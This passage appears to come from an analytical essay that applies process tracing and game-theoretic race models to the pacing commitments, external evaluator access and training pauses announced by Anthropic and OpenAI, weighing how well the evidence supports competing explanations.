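The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to check whether safety practices match the company's claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

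Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for anyone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same. We would expect this order of events if one developer started safe and the other copied it, but both may have been responding to the same things. Unlike the randomly paired strangers in the race experiment, Anthropic and OpenAI follow the same news and compete for the same staff and investors. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Their employees were also pressing them. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people at frontier laboratories signed a letter about being able to pace AI development, and that both companies endorsed it.

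Reputation is another possible explanation. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions one reading of Amodei's essay as marketing for that listing, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

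How much each step slows a company down is more informative than the order in which the companies spoke. Giving an evaluator a desk and a password barely slows a company, whereas limiting the rate of progress slows it a great deal. Anthropic took the first step alone and proposed to take the second together with others. The race mechanism predicts this choice for a company that wants to be careful but fears falling behind. A company interested mainly in its reputation might choose the same way, so we would want to know whether Anthropic would keep its evaluators if OpenAI removed its own.

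In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them. Acting before a law binds one's rivals seems to be evidence against the race mechanism, but the evidence is weaker if managers thought the law would probably pass, because they would then have lost little by acting early.

There is hardly any evidence on whether laggards take more risks. Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI the two dominant companies at the frontier, so each pause came from a company at or near the front. That fits the prediction, but we would also need to know what the companies behind them were doing, and a company that skips a test has no reason to announce it. Suppose, as another invented example, that one in ten laggards that cut a precaution would admit it. If we had thought there was a 50% chance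 that a particular laggard had cut one, hearing no admission should lower this only to 47%.

### Do conditional strategies explain the pauses?

OpenAI's pauses refute only the version of the race models in which developers are always safe or always unsafe. However, the conditional strategies in the experiment don't explain the pauses very well either. A developer that copies its rival's last move slows down after its rival has, but OpenAI attributed its pauses to its own incidents and test results.

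Fudenberg and Koh describe behaviour that fits better. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm with a clear lead races until its capabilities are a certain distance ahead of safety research, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. OpenAI's account of stopping, strengthening its safeguards and starting again looks rather like this, and Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead is closer still.

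A defender of the model can explain any behavior if there are enough strategies to choose from. Suppose we record whether a company was safe or unsafe in each of four quarters, which gives 16 possible patterns. If developers never change their conduct, only two of the patterns can occur. If we add the two conditional strategies and know what the rival did, at most four can. But if we don't know what the rival did, all 16 can occur, because for any pattern we can invent a rival whose moves the company would have been copying. Conditional strategies therefore make the model untestable only when nobody can see how careful the other companies are, which is largely the case now.

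Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium rules out more. A firm that is strictly behind always races, so a pause by a laboratory that everyone agreed was behind would be evidence against this equilibrium. Such agreement would be hard to reach because companies keep their newest systems private. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations in its policy applies.

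The paper is dated 24 September 2026, after both of OpenAI's pauses had begun, so neither pause can count as confirming a prediction. The next pause could confirm one if someone records beforehand which companies are ahead.

### Few cases and no race without rivals

OpenAI's two pauses are not independent tests of the race mechanism, because both followed security failures at the same company within a few months. Suppose that a pause is half as likely if the mechanism is at work as if it isn't. One pause would then lower the probability that the mechanism is at work from 0.5 to 0.33, and a second, independent pause would lower it to 0.2. If the second pause happened mainly because the first had set a precedent, the probability should stay close to 0.33.

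The companies also reported their own motives. A company that weakens a promise would rather blame its competitors than its own ambition, and one that stops training would rather talk about responsibility than about a faulty product. Actions that set a company back deserve more weight than its explanations for them. AI executives also know the arguments about races. Anthropic's policy and Amodei's essay both mention a "race to the bottom", and managers used to thinking in these terms may explain a decision that way whatever its actual cause.

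We can't observe how the same laboratories would behave without rivals. A company that paused for two weeks might have paused for two months if it had no rivals. Such pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a laboratory from slowing down, but competition may still make laboratories less careful than they would otherwise be, which is the claim that interests most people.

Process tracing can't supply the missing comparison, but better records would make its tests more severe. If laboratories let the embedded evaluators attend the meetings where managers decide when to test and when to launch, the evaluators could record the reasons people give before anyone knows the outcome, and whether anyone mentions a competitor's plans. Laboratories would also have to let them publish those notes eventually, including any that make the laboratory look hurried.
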